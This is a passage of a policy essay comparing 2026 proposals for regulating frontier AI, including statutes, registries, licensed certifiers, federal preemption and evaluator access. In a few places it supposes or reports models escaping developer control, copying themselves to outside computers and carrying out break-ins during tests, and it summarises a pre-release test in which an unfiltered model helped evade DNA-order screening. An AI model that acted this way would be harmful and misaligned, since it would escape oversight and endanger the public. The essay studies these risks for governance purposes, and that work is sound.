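Microsoft also wants legislation to settle the government's powers before a crisis. The legislation would require government testing before the release of the most advanced models, whose capabilities may be new and whose risks are less well understood. Officials could first demand information, tests or safeguards, then set conditions on a model's use and, if necessary, restrict access to computing power or impose stronger public control. A regulator that could only issue fines and bans might hesitate to ban a model on uncertain evidence, but one with these wider powers could order another test.

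Microsoft focuses more than ARI on what happens after safeguards fail. It would make reports of critical incidents compulsory and create a separate, protected way to share near misses. It also wants governments and companies to agree on response procedures and practice them. Many of these measures are interfaces, which Microsoft presents as complements to regulation. Its framework would also require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to identify their customers. This would add to Microsoft's own costs, since it is one of those companies.

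Some national leaders want rules that reach across borders. In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched the international appeal that Komaitis partly endorsed. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls for mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. It leaves United Nations members to explore the idea of a new international institution, and adds verification to the institution's possible tasks.

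The appeal adds political weight to the case for binding rules but doesn't create any. It directs its demand for "mandatory" testing at companies without specifying who would compel them. The proposed institution would bring governments together in an emergency, but the text gives it no power to order a halt. Twenty-two leaders signed at first, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026) reported that 26 countries supported the appeal by September 25, but that the United States and China had not joined. Those two governments have the most direct authority over the leading developers. *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reported that governments and AI companies also pledged in Paris on November 9 to test powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents. Supporters of a statute would expect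 such pledges to hold only while keeping them requires little sacrifice.

### Regulatory capture

Companies that propose rules for their own industry have a commercial interest in those rules. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slower pace. A general slowdown could help the leader stay ahead. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control.

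David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, argued that the November outline would create fixed costs that large labs can absorb and startups cannot. If following the law cost $20 million a year, that would equal 1 percent of the training budget for a developer that spends $2 billion on training and 20 percent for one that spends $100 million. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he objected to a threshold of 10^25 operations, about one-hundredth of the computing used for leading models.

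*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of Sacks's role, describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive investments in AI. Since both sides could profit from getting their way, it is better to judge each rule by whom it would burden.

ARI's thresholds address much of the complaint about startups, because a company that adapts small models for business customers would fall well below them. But as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify. Training methods are becoming more efficient, so a model below the threshold may eventually match today's best. ARI would have the regulator adjust the threshold when that happens, which could bring smaller companies under the law and revive Sacks's objection. No threshold can fully spare small developers from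 regulation while also protecting the public from dangerous small models.

How Amodei's waiting period would affect competition depends on its wording. If it applied only to a model much stronger than any other company's, the leader would have to wait while its rivals caught up. If it applied to any model much stronger than the same company's last one, everyone would wait and the leader would probably keep its lead. Legislators worried about capture should prefer the first version, although it would let a company in second place automate its research without waiting.

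Companies can also capture a regulator by supplying most of its expertise. ARI would restrict moves between jobs at developers and jobs examining them, and would rotate examiners. Developers would pay private evaluators through a fund run by the regulator, and no evaluator could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Developers would still have some influence because they would know the most about their models. But they already write their own safety frameworks with almost no outside control, so a statute with these protections would very probably leave them with less influence over the rules than they have now.

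Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. People harmed by an AI product could sue its maker, which would give the maker a reason to be careful. Liability works best when the harm is limited and its cause is clear. A near miss may leave nobody with a reason to sue, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. A legislature can also combine liability with regulation. Europe's strict product liability rules will apply alongside the AI Act from December 9, 2026, and under ARI's plan, developers who follow federal standards could still be sued.

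### Keeping the law up to date

A statute can also preserve assumptions that soon prove wrong. It might measure danger by the computing power used in training just as developers learn to build strong models with less, or omit a danger nobody has noticed yet. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If legislators are that slow, a detailed law could be out of date before it takes effect.

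ARI proposes putting only the broad duties in the statute and delegating the details to a regulator, which could change them without a new act of Congress. For example, the law would list the five dangers, and the regulator could add others. The regulator would also review the computing threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. Congress would set broad categories for the reports on automated research, and the regulator would decide what to measure and when the reports are due.

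The regulator could use this flexibility mostly to tighten the rules. It could not remove any of the original dangers, and new standards could never allow a lower margin of safety than earlier ones. These limits stop a regulator from giving in to pressure from developers, but they could also make a mistaken rule hard to undo. If a required test turned out to measure nothing useful, ARI would let the regulator drop it only after showing that the public would be no less safe, and defenders of the test could dispute that.

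ARI's scheme would therefore expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, with reviews of each part before then. The deadline would force legislators to reconsider the law, but nine years is a long time in AI. Nine years before 2026, researchers had only just published the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. A deadlocked Congress could also let a useful law lapse. Regular rule-making is the better protection against outdated rules, and the expiry date is a last resort.

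### If the regulator is weak

A comprehensive statute relies heavily on the regulator. If a government severely underfunds the regulator or appoints a leader who doesn't want to enforce the law, developers may meet the formal requirements while dangerous models go unexamined, and the public may assume that someone is in control. The damage would be greater if the statute had also displaced state laws, leaving no other regulator to step in.

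ARI tries to avoid this by keeping other institutions in place. States could set stricter rules than the federal ones, and following federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. Victims could still sue, the law would protect whistleblowers, and private evaluators might eventually provide a second opinion. These protections give the proposal the main strength of polycentric governance, which is that one institution can act when another fails.

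Courts, whistleblowers and states would not help much in an emergency that required an immediate halt, because only the senior federal officials named in the statute could order one. A court could review the order afterward. If the officials ignored a warning, a whistleblower could make it public and a state could investigate the developer, but neither could use the federal emergency power.

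## Positions between the two

Several writers would use law more sparingly than ARI or Amodei but would not rely on developers' goodwill. They would have legislators settle a few matters now and leave the rest to agencies, private certifiers or the developers themselves.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now while building up their ability to regulate well later. They start from four assumptions:

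- Within ten years, AI may change society as much as the industrial revolution did.
- Nobody can reliably predict what such systems will do or how best to govern them.
- A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

Winter and Bullock fear that detailed rules would soon be out of date, like the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers almost immediately made mostly obsolete. But if governments wait until the danger is obvious, they will have no time to hire experts or set up secure channels for sensitive information.

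The plan still needs some legislation. Congress would require developers to publish safety policies and report confidentially to a federal agency, and would later add independent audits. It would protect employees who warn the government of a serious danger, even when nobody has broken a law. It would also give CAISI a legal basis and more money, and let a regulator define "frontier model" and update the definition. Developers would still decide what to train and release.

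Winter and Bullock think these measures would reduce risk without hindering innovation much, because taxpayers, rather than developers, would bear most of the expense. They point to a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. By their estimate, it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, including on more experts than current work requires and a reserve of private specialists for emergencies.

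The claim that the plan places little burden on developers is convincing for reports and whistleblower protection. It is a little weaker for audits, which take up developers' time and expose trade secrets, as Winter and Bullock partly concede. But the burden is light largely because the plan gives officials no new power to stop developers, and officials may need that power in a fast-moving crisis.

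If a developer reported that a model had begun copying itself to outside computers, officials under this plan would understand the report and could share it through channels they already used. Winter and Bullock are right that agencies could not improvise this coordination in a day. But if the developer refused to shut the model down, officials would have to rely on whatever emergency powers they already had.

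Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because governments can abuse them. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which the government appeared to be using such powers to punish the company for its position in contract negotiations. But they warn that a voluntary standard cannot bind a company that abandons it during a national emergency. Congress is unlikely to act in time, since by their count it enacted only 27 laws in 2023.

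The plan therefore suits a crisis that develops over months much better than one that develops over hours. Legislators could prepare for a faster crisis with one of Winter and Bullock's own tools, a conditional rule that is passed in advance but takes effect only after a specified event. Such a rule could authorize a short halt if a model escaped its developer's control. This power would be much narrower than those in a general emergency law, though somebody would still have to decide whether the event had happened.

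### Registries and licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks debates about AI focus too much on what the rules should be and too little on the processes that produce and enforce them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she proposes laws to create three such processes.

One intermediate proposal is a national registry of frontier models. Before offering a model in the country, a developer would confidentially tell the government how much computing power and data it had used, how it had tested the model, and what it knew about the risks. The model would not have to pass any test. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered or face penalties, much as employers must check that a new worker may legally work in the country.

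A developer would register because it could not otherwise sell to law-abiding businesses. Foreign developers that wanted American customers would have the same incentive. Officials could also suspend a registration, which Hadfield compares to an off-switch. If customers' software checked the registry each time it used the model, most commercial use could stop within minutes of a suspension.

The switch would not stop a developer from using its own model, because no customer would be involved. In the example of the unreleased model that can break into water utilities, the developer's engineers could keep using it. Officials might also hesitate to suspend a model that thousands of hospitals and banks relied on, because the suspension itself could cause an emergency.

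Hadfield would also register AI agents, so that people who dealt with one would know whom to sue. An agent told to earn $1 million from online sales might sign contracts, hire workers and set prices for days without supervision. If it cheated a supplier, the supplier would need the name and address of someone legally responsible. Honest businesses would have good reason to refuse to deal with an unregistered agent. But criminals could use unregistered agents against people who didn't check, so the registry would help more with commercial disputes than with attacks.

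Her most ambitious proposal is a regulatory market, which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set outcomes, which might include that a model not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than other tools already do. Licensed private regulators would turn each outcome into tests and rules, and every covered developer would have to hire one of them. The regulators would compete for customers, which would give them a reason to invest in cheaper and better tests.

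A developer might prefer the most lenient private regulator. Hadfield answers that a private regulator could lose its license, and with it all its business, if it failed to achieve the government's outcomes. This threat works best when officials can measure the outcomes, as they can by counting crashes involving self-driving cars. For biological attacks, officials cannot wait for the harm to occur, so they would have to judge the private regulators' tests directly, which requires much of the expertise that the government lacks. Hadfield accepts that the scheme depends on the government's ability to oversee the private regulators.

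The small number of frontier developers creates another difficulty. A private AI regulator with only two or three large customers could lose much of its income if it were strict with one of them and that developer switched to a competitor. Hadfield cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American securities brokers under government supervision, as a partial precedent, but it has no competitor, so brokers cannot threaten to switch.

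### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House, proposes a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private certifiers. A developer that met a certifier's standards and passed a yearly audit would gain protection from some tort claims (civil lawsuits over injury or loss).

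The protection would cover harm that users caused by misusing a model. If criminals used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital normally could not sue the developer. It still could if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers would also remain liable for their own use of a model, for instance if it escaped during testing and defrauded people.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers generally do not have to compensate the victims of customers' crimes. He fears that judges and juries with no special expertise would otherwise set the first AI safety standards through individual lawsuits. A developer worried about unpredictable verdicts could accept a stricter but more predictable private standard instead.

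To discourage developers from seeking out a lax certifier, Ball proposes that if the commission revoked a certifier's license for negligence, all of that certifier's clients would lose their protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. This safeguard could fail if most developers used the same certifier, because the commission might hesitate to revoke a license when doing so would expose them all to lawsuits at once.

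The bargain also depends on how much developers fear being sued. A company that expected to win its cases or settle them cheaply could stay outside the scheme. Victims would lose a possible source of compensation as soon as a developer joined, even if the certifier turned out to be incompetent. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a danger would lose its own money, so it would have a stronger incentive than a certifier to judge the danger accurately, at least for harms small enough for it to cover.

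Ball also suggests weaker versions. The law could limit protection to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. Or it could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but let a victim try to prove otherwise.

California considered the presumption and dropped it. An early version of SB 813 would have given it to certified developers, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By the summer of 2026, the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal.

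The law that the governor signed in September contains neither the presumption nor the commission. Under GovBuddy's text of *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide how to approve "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one, and a court may consider an audit as evidence but need not treat it as decisive. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a companion law creates a registry of AI auditors. California has therefore begun to set up Ball's certifiers, but without the main incentive that was meant to get developers to hire them.

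A bill in Congress also proposes licensed verifiers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would establish federal oversight of frontier AI. Fathom, which supports the bill, says it would hold developers and competing verifiers to one standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, without requiring any one testing method by law.

### Regulating companies instead of models or uses

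In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that any law on frontier AI should cover large developers as companies.

A law that regulates models has to define when a modified model becomes a new one, which is difficult when developers keep updating and combining their models. If it relies on a computing threshold, it must also state which computations count. Legislators who regulate uses have to anticipate what people will do with AI, and their law can cover far too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required a small business to write a risk assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

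Their sample wording instead covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators would still have to define that research and decide when related companies count as one developer. A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already deal with similar tricks in banking and labor law. The attempt would also be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier.

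This approach changes what developers have to report as well as who has to report it. A covered developer could report at fixed intervals on dangerous capabilities in anything it was training, storing or using, without first deciding whether it had made a "new model". The law could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a saboteur on the staff or the theft of a secret training method. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, the serious danger comes from a developer using a highly autonomous model that lacks information about making biological weapons together with a weaker model that has it.

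A spending threshold also avoids giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, which they would have if legal duties began only when they found one. Its main weakness is that dangerous models may come from smaller companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. The state laws and ARI's plan already partly resemble their approach because they combine a computing threshold with a measure of the company's size.

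Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what covered companies would have to do. The law could require only disclosure, or it could impose constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

### A short law that requires the interfaces

Together, these proposals point toward a short law whose main purpose is to make interfaces compulsory. It would identify the covered developers by their spending and then settle a few practical matters:

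- what evaluators may see, and for how long;
- which incidents and test results developers must report, to whom and how quickly;
- who must pass each report on, and to which other institutions;
- which agency leads the response to each kind of emergency;
- what penalty applies to anyone who fails to do their part.

The law would leave the technical details to agencies and evaluators, who could change them as the technology changed. It would not set safety standards or require a license to release a model. In the water utility example, the law would set a deadline for telling CISA about the finding, but the developer would still decide whether its engineers could keep using the model.

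Supporters of a comprehensive statute can object that a compromise law would be too thin to enforce. A developer could file every report on time while continuing a dangerous project, and officials could not see what the reports left out. SB 813 shows how little a short law can do. Its published text has fewer than 1,700 words, and it doesn't require developers to use the organizations it creates.

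To meet this objection, the law would need at least two enforcement powers, one to demand a developer's records and another to impose fines large enough to deter violations. Its duties would then be easier to enforce than a general duty to be safe, because a regulator can more easily prove that a company missed a deadline than that its safety policy was inadequate. But the regulator still could not stop a company that honestly reported a danger and then ignored it.

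People who prefer voluntary interfaces can object that the law would not stay short. The regulator would ask for inspectors to check whether reports were complete. The inspectors would want standards to judge by, and legislators would probably add a power to stop models after the first time a developer ignored a serious warning. Each step would be reasonable, but together they would produce the comprehensive statute that the short law was meant to replace, without a debate on whether the country wanted one. Regulating companies would make this easier, since legislators could keep adding duties for the same few developers.

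A short law could also become part of a much larger bill before passing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, puts CAISI, transparency rules, independent audits and whistleblower protection in the same title as provisions on "federalization". Winter and Bullock note that Congress usually combines preemption, the displacement of state laws, with new federal rules. Legislators who wanted only interfaces might therefore have to accept limits on the states.

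SB 813 lost much of its content on the way to passage, which suggests that passing a law with too little in it is at least as great a danger as letting the regulator's powers grow. Growth is also easier to control, because the law could expressly bar the regulator from halting a model without a new act of the legislature. But that restriction would be harmful in a fast emergency, when officials might need to stop a model before legislators could meet.

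## Whether legislatures can pass one comprehensive law and keep it current

A comprehensive statute helps only if a legislature passes it before an emergency and revises it as models change. The European Union has passed such a law and is now finding out how much it covers. The US Congress has produced several serious drafts since June 2026 but has passed none.

### The drafts in Congress

Federal politicians first tried to remove state AI laws without putting much in their place. According to CSIS, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws in 2025 and dropped it. That December, a presidential order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would displace state laws.

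Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a different bargain in June in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The federal government would adopt the leading state rules on frontier AI, and the states would stop regulating how companies develop models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and would fine companies up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft also provides for incident reports, outside audits and a licensed private verifier to judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate. CAISI would run the scheme on an authorized budget of $100 million a year,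 though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Preemption would end after three years and would not affect state laws on how people use AI. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, which would help if the federal government neglected to. But Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it did too little to justify displacing state laws.

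The draft would also extend a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call reports that a long-term renewal has stalled, partly because of political objections to CISA. A slow Congress can therefore hold back interfaces too, when companies need legal protection to share information.

Seven weeks later, the sponsors put their frontier rules into a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, gives its introduction date as July 23 and notes that it went to two House committees. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the company:

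- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish a transparency report when deploying it and report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also publish a safety framework that met federal minimum requirements, and undergo a yearly audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a licensed verifier, which could see its unredacted records at any time.

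The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce temporarily suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It therefore fits the definition of a comprehensive statute, even though it has only nine sections.

The sponsors narrowed preemption to state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but they removed its expiry date. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption in an endorsement republished by Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* acknowledged the improvements but objected that a developer would still decide first whether to release a dangerous model, by weighing the model's benefits against its risks.

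The bill also lacks the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that employees could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel and then lose their jobs for it.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess,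 saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

Two House plans from November would instead keep stronger state laws in force. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced one of them on November 19, as an outline rather than a finished bill. This approach would meet the safety groups' main objection, but it would give up the uniform national rules that many supporters of a federal law want most.

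### How far the bills have moved

In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) wrote on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The number depends on what counts as an AI bill. A day earlier, ten House members from both parties had told House leaders in a letter that committees had already reported "dozens" of bipartisan bills (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). That same day, the House passed a bill on the electricity costs of data centers, but it does not regulate frontier models.

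Neither number is much evidence of whether Congress can pass a comprehensive statute. The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026) reported in August that no federal framework had advanced out of committee. The 11 bills show that Congress can agree on parts of AI policy, but they may make its progress on frontier safety look greater than it was.

The summer's incidents did not change Congress's schedule. The ten House members cited the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason to act immediately, but *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill on emergency shutdown, Josh Hawley had a safety bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*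 (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of these. By late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described the electricity bill as the only AI measure Congress could plausibly finish before the November elections.

Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Legislators can draft quickly, as Obernolte and Trahan did when they substantially rewrote their proposal in seven weeks, but they have more trouble agreeing on what happens to state laws and who tests the models. More incidents might make a law seem more urgent, but they would not settle either question.

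### The AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The EU shows that a large legislature can pass a comprehensive law. It took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforceable rules for general-purpose models:

- **April 2021:** The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **December 2023:** The European Parliament and the member states agree on its main terms.
- **June 2024:** The EU enacts the law, which enters into force in August.
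- **August 2025:** The duties for general-purpose models begin.
- **August 2026:** The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties.
- **August 2027:** Models that were on the market before August 2025 must also comply.

The Commission's original proposal sorted AI by its uses and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators added such rules late. CSIS reports that national governments were reluctant to impose them. The duties for the most capable models are broadly worded, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details.

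The EU's slow process helped in this case, although the late addition is often treated as proof that legislation cannot keep up. If the EU had finished the law in early 2022, it would have needed an amendment to cover the models that now matter most. Legislators were lucky with the timing and can't count on the next big change arriving before the final vote.

The EU has already had to postpone other parts of the Act. The duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to begin in August 2026 but will now begin in December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products have moved from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

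The Commission has used its new powers cautiously. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about break-ins their models carried out during tests. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. It had therefore neither opened a formal investigation nor imposed a fine in its first four months with these powers.

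The Commission's legal position is also uncertain. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were already questioning in October whether the Act covered internal research, given its research exemption. Even if the Commission wins, the case shows how an old assumption can weaken a law. The legislators who wrote the exemption expected the main dangers to begin when a company put a model on the market.

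### Which parts of a law can change quickly

The Act is easier to update where legislators left room for judgment. For example, the AI Office can place a model in the strictest category even if it falls below the computing threshold. CSIS contrasts this with an abandoned clause in California's SB 53, which would have had the attorney general report on dangerous smaller developers but required another law before the state could cover them.

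The FRONTIER Act is less flexible in this respect. According to the official summary, the regulator could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. The regulator could therefore release companies from the law as training runs grew, but if a small company found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, Congress would probably have to amend the law to cover it. Legislators who wanted to protect startups could keep the high thresholds and still let the regulator designate individual models, as the EU does.

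The American bill was written later, and it expressly covers models that a developer uses only inside the company. That would leave less room for legal dispute after an incident like those of 2026. Waiting has left the United States without a federal law, but it has also let the drafters learn from events.

Even when a legislature delegates details to a regulator, updates can be slow. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines a federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June. Khan points out that an American agency cannot rewrite binding rules at will. It normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons for each change. This protects the public from rules written in private with the industry, but an update can take many months.

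A legislature can keep thresholds and testing methods fairly current if it delegates them well. It will have much more trouble updating the law's basic scope, such as whether the law covers research, because only another act can change that.

### Agreement among the states without Congress

While Congress debated, the states and other governments moved toward similar rules. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments. All nine called for a safety framework, publication of at least part of it, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks.

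The agreement among the nine frameworks is weaker evidence that these measures work than nine independent judgments would be. CSIS attributes the agreement partly to the same people working in several places. For instance, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead the work on Europe's Code of Practice. The same few companies also lobbied everywhere. CSIS calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator and finds that the more demanding state bills failed, while those closer to existing industry practice became law.

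Khan is more doubtful that the state laws, the European code, CAISI's agreements and the companies' own commitments are compatible. They do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so combining them would take a lot of drafting. Khan's point applies best to differences between the United States and Europe, since the three enacted state laws share a template.

The convergence undercuts the claim that nothing will happen without one comprehensive law. It doesn't show that voluntary interfaces are enough, because California, New York and Illinois all used legislation. None of their laws gives a regulator the power to stop a dangerous model. A federal statute would add fairly little to what the states have done if it only required disclosure, but it could add a great deal if it let someone act on what developers disclose.

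### Whether state laws help or delay a federal one

State laws have served as drafts for federal legislation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the June draft's frontier-model provisions borrowed heavily from the three states' laws. OpenAI's blueprint calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states work out the rules and Congress then adopts them nationally.

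Having several states write laws also preserved ideas that one state rejected. CSIS reports that California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York dropped a similar requirement from its act, but Illinois kept one as a yearly audit. Congress could then build on the Illinois version. The FRONTIER Act goes further by having a verifier judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate.

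The state laws may also have reduced the pressure for a federal one. Developers already follow the state rules across the country, so legislators can assume that developers face some oversight. A developer that complies with those rules gains little from a federal law with the same requirements unless it stops other states from adding more, so companies have reason to care more about preemption than about the new federal duties.

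But there is little evidence that this explains the delay. Members of Congress who called for action in September did not treat the state laws as sufficient, and the reported disputes were about preemption and testing. A more likely explanation is that the state laws gave Congress most of the text for a bill but also created its hardest dispute, over whether federal law should preempt them. A federal bill that left stronger state laws in place would avoid much of that dispute, though it might lose the support of companies and legislators who want a single set of rules.

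### Preemption before the federal system works

Khan's main warning is that if a federal law preempts state laws before its own system is ready, developers could spend years without a working system at either level. Congress can displace state laws on the day the president signs a bill, but it cannot create reliable tests for loss of control that quickly, or train and license the people who would run them.

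ARI makes the same objection to the FRONTIER Act. Preemption would apply immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to develop. The bill gives a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write the rules for safety frameworks and for licensing verifiers. Khan's comparison with an earlier law suggests the deadline is optimistic. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

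The gap would be larger for some duties than others. Khan considers transparency reports the easiest part to set up, because developers already publish them and Congress could copy existing templates. Independent audits are harder to set up, but Illinois does not require its first ones until 2028, so a federal system that met its deadlines might be ready in time. The gap could affect incident reporting immediately, because California's emergency office already receives reports and the federal official who would take over has no staff or office yet.

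An expiry date would not solve this problem. DLA Piper notes that two of the June draft's three sections on frontier AI would lapse after three years. If it took two years to license enough verifiers, they would have one year to work before the duty to hire them expired.

Europe handled a similar difficulty by postponing duties when the standards for them were late. Doing the same in the United States would be dangerous if Congress had already displaced the state laws, because developers would have no binding rules on the subject until the federal rules took effect.

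Several proposals could close the gap. The government examiners in ARI's plan could start before a private market exists, and ARI would attach conditions to preemption. Khan suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asks for federal minimum standards that states could exceed. State protections would then stay in place if the federal government were slow to start.

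Congress could also keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working. State incident reporting might end only once a staffed federal office had received and answered test reports, and state audits only once there were enough licensed verifiers for every covered developer. Companies would face overlapping rules for a while, but the extra cost should be small because they already follow the state versions. The law would have to define these conditions precisely, or a hostile or underfunded agency could declare the federal system ready when it had only published the rules.

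## Whether evaluators get the access they need without compulsion

Most of these laws and bills rely on someone outside the developer to examine its models or records. In 2026 several developers voluntarily gave evaluators extensive access, including to unreleased models and internal files. But the developers set the terms, and in September British government testers did not get access to at least one important model.

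### What each level of access allows an evaluator to conclude

Anyone can buy access to a released model and send it questions, so an evaluator needs no permission to test it this way, and the developer gives up no secrets and almost no time. If the model explains how to do something dangerous, the evaluator has shown that ordinary users can get that help. A refusal proves much less, because another wording might work, and even if none does, the model may still contain the information. This kind of testing also can't start until the model is on sale.

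To measure what a model can do, an evaluator needs a version with fewer safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much difference this makes. SecureBio, which studies biological threats, received several versions of the same OpenAI model. One had all the safeguards customers would get, another lacked the separate filters that block dangerous biology requests, and a third had no biological safeguards.

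One test measured whether the model would help someone get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The version with full safeguards refused every request, but the version without filters refused only 2 percent. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request even with their filters off. An evaluator who could use only the public version would have missed this fault, which mattered because attackers sometimes get around filters and developers may turn them off for trusted customers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without filters.

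This kind of access takes more work from the developer, which has to prepare extra versions, protect a model that could help an attacker who stole an evaluator's login, and leave enough time for testing before release. SecureBio got access on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. Even with this access, a test without safeguards does not measure the danger to the public, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports hacking tests with the safeguards disabled.

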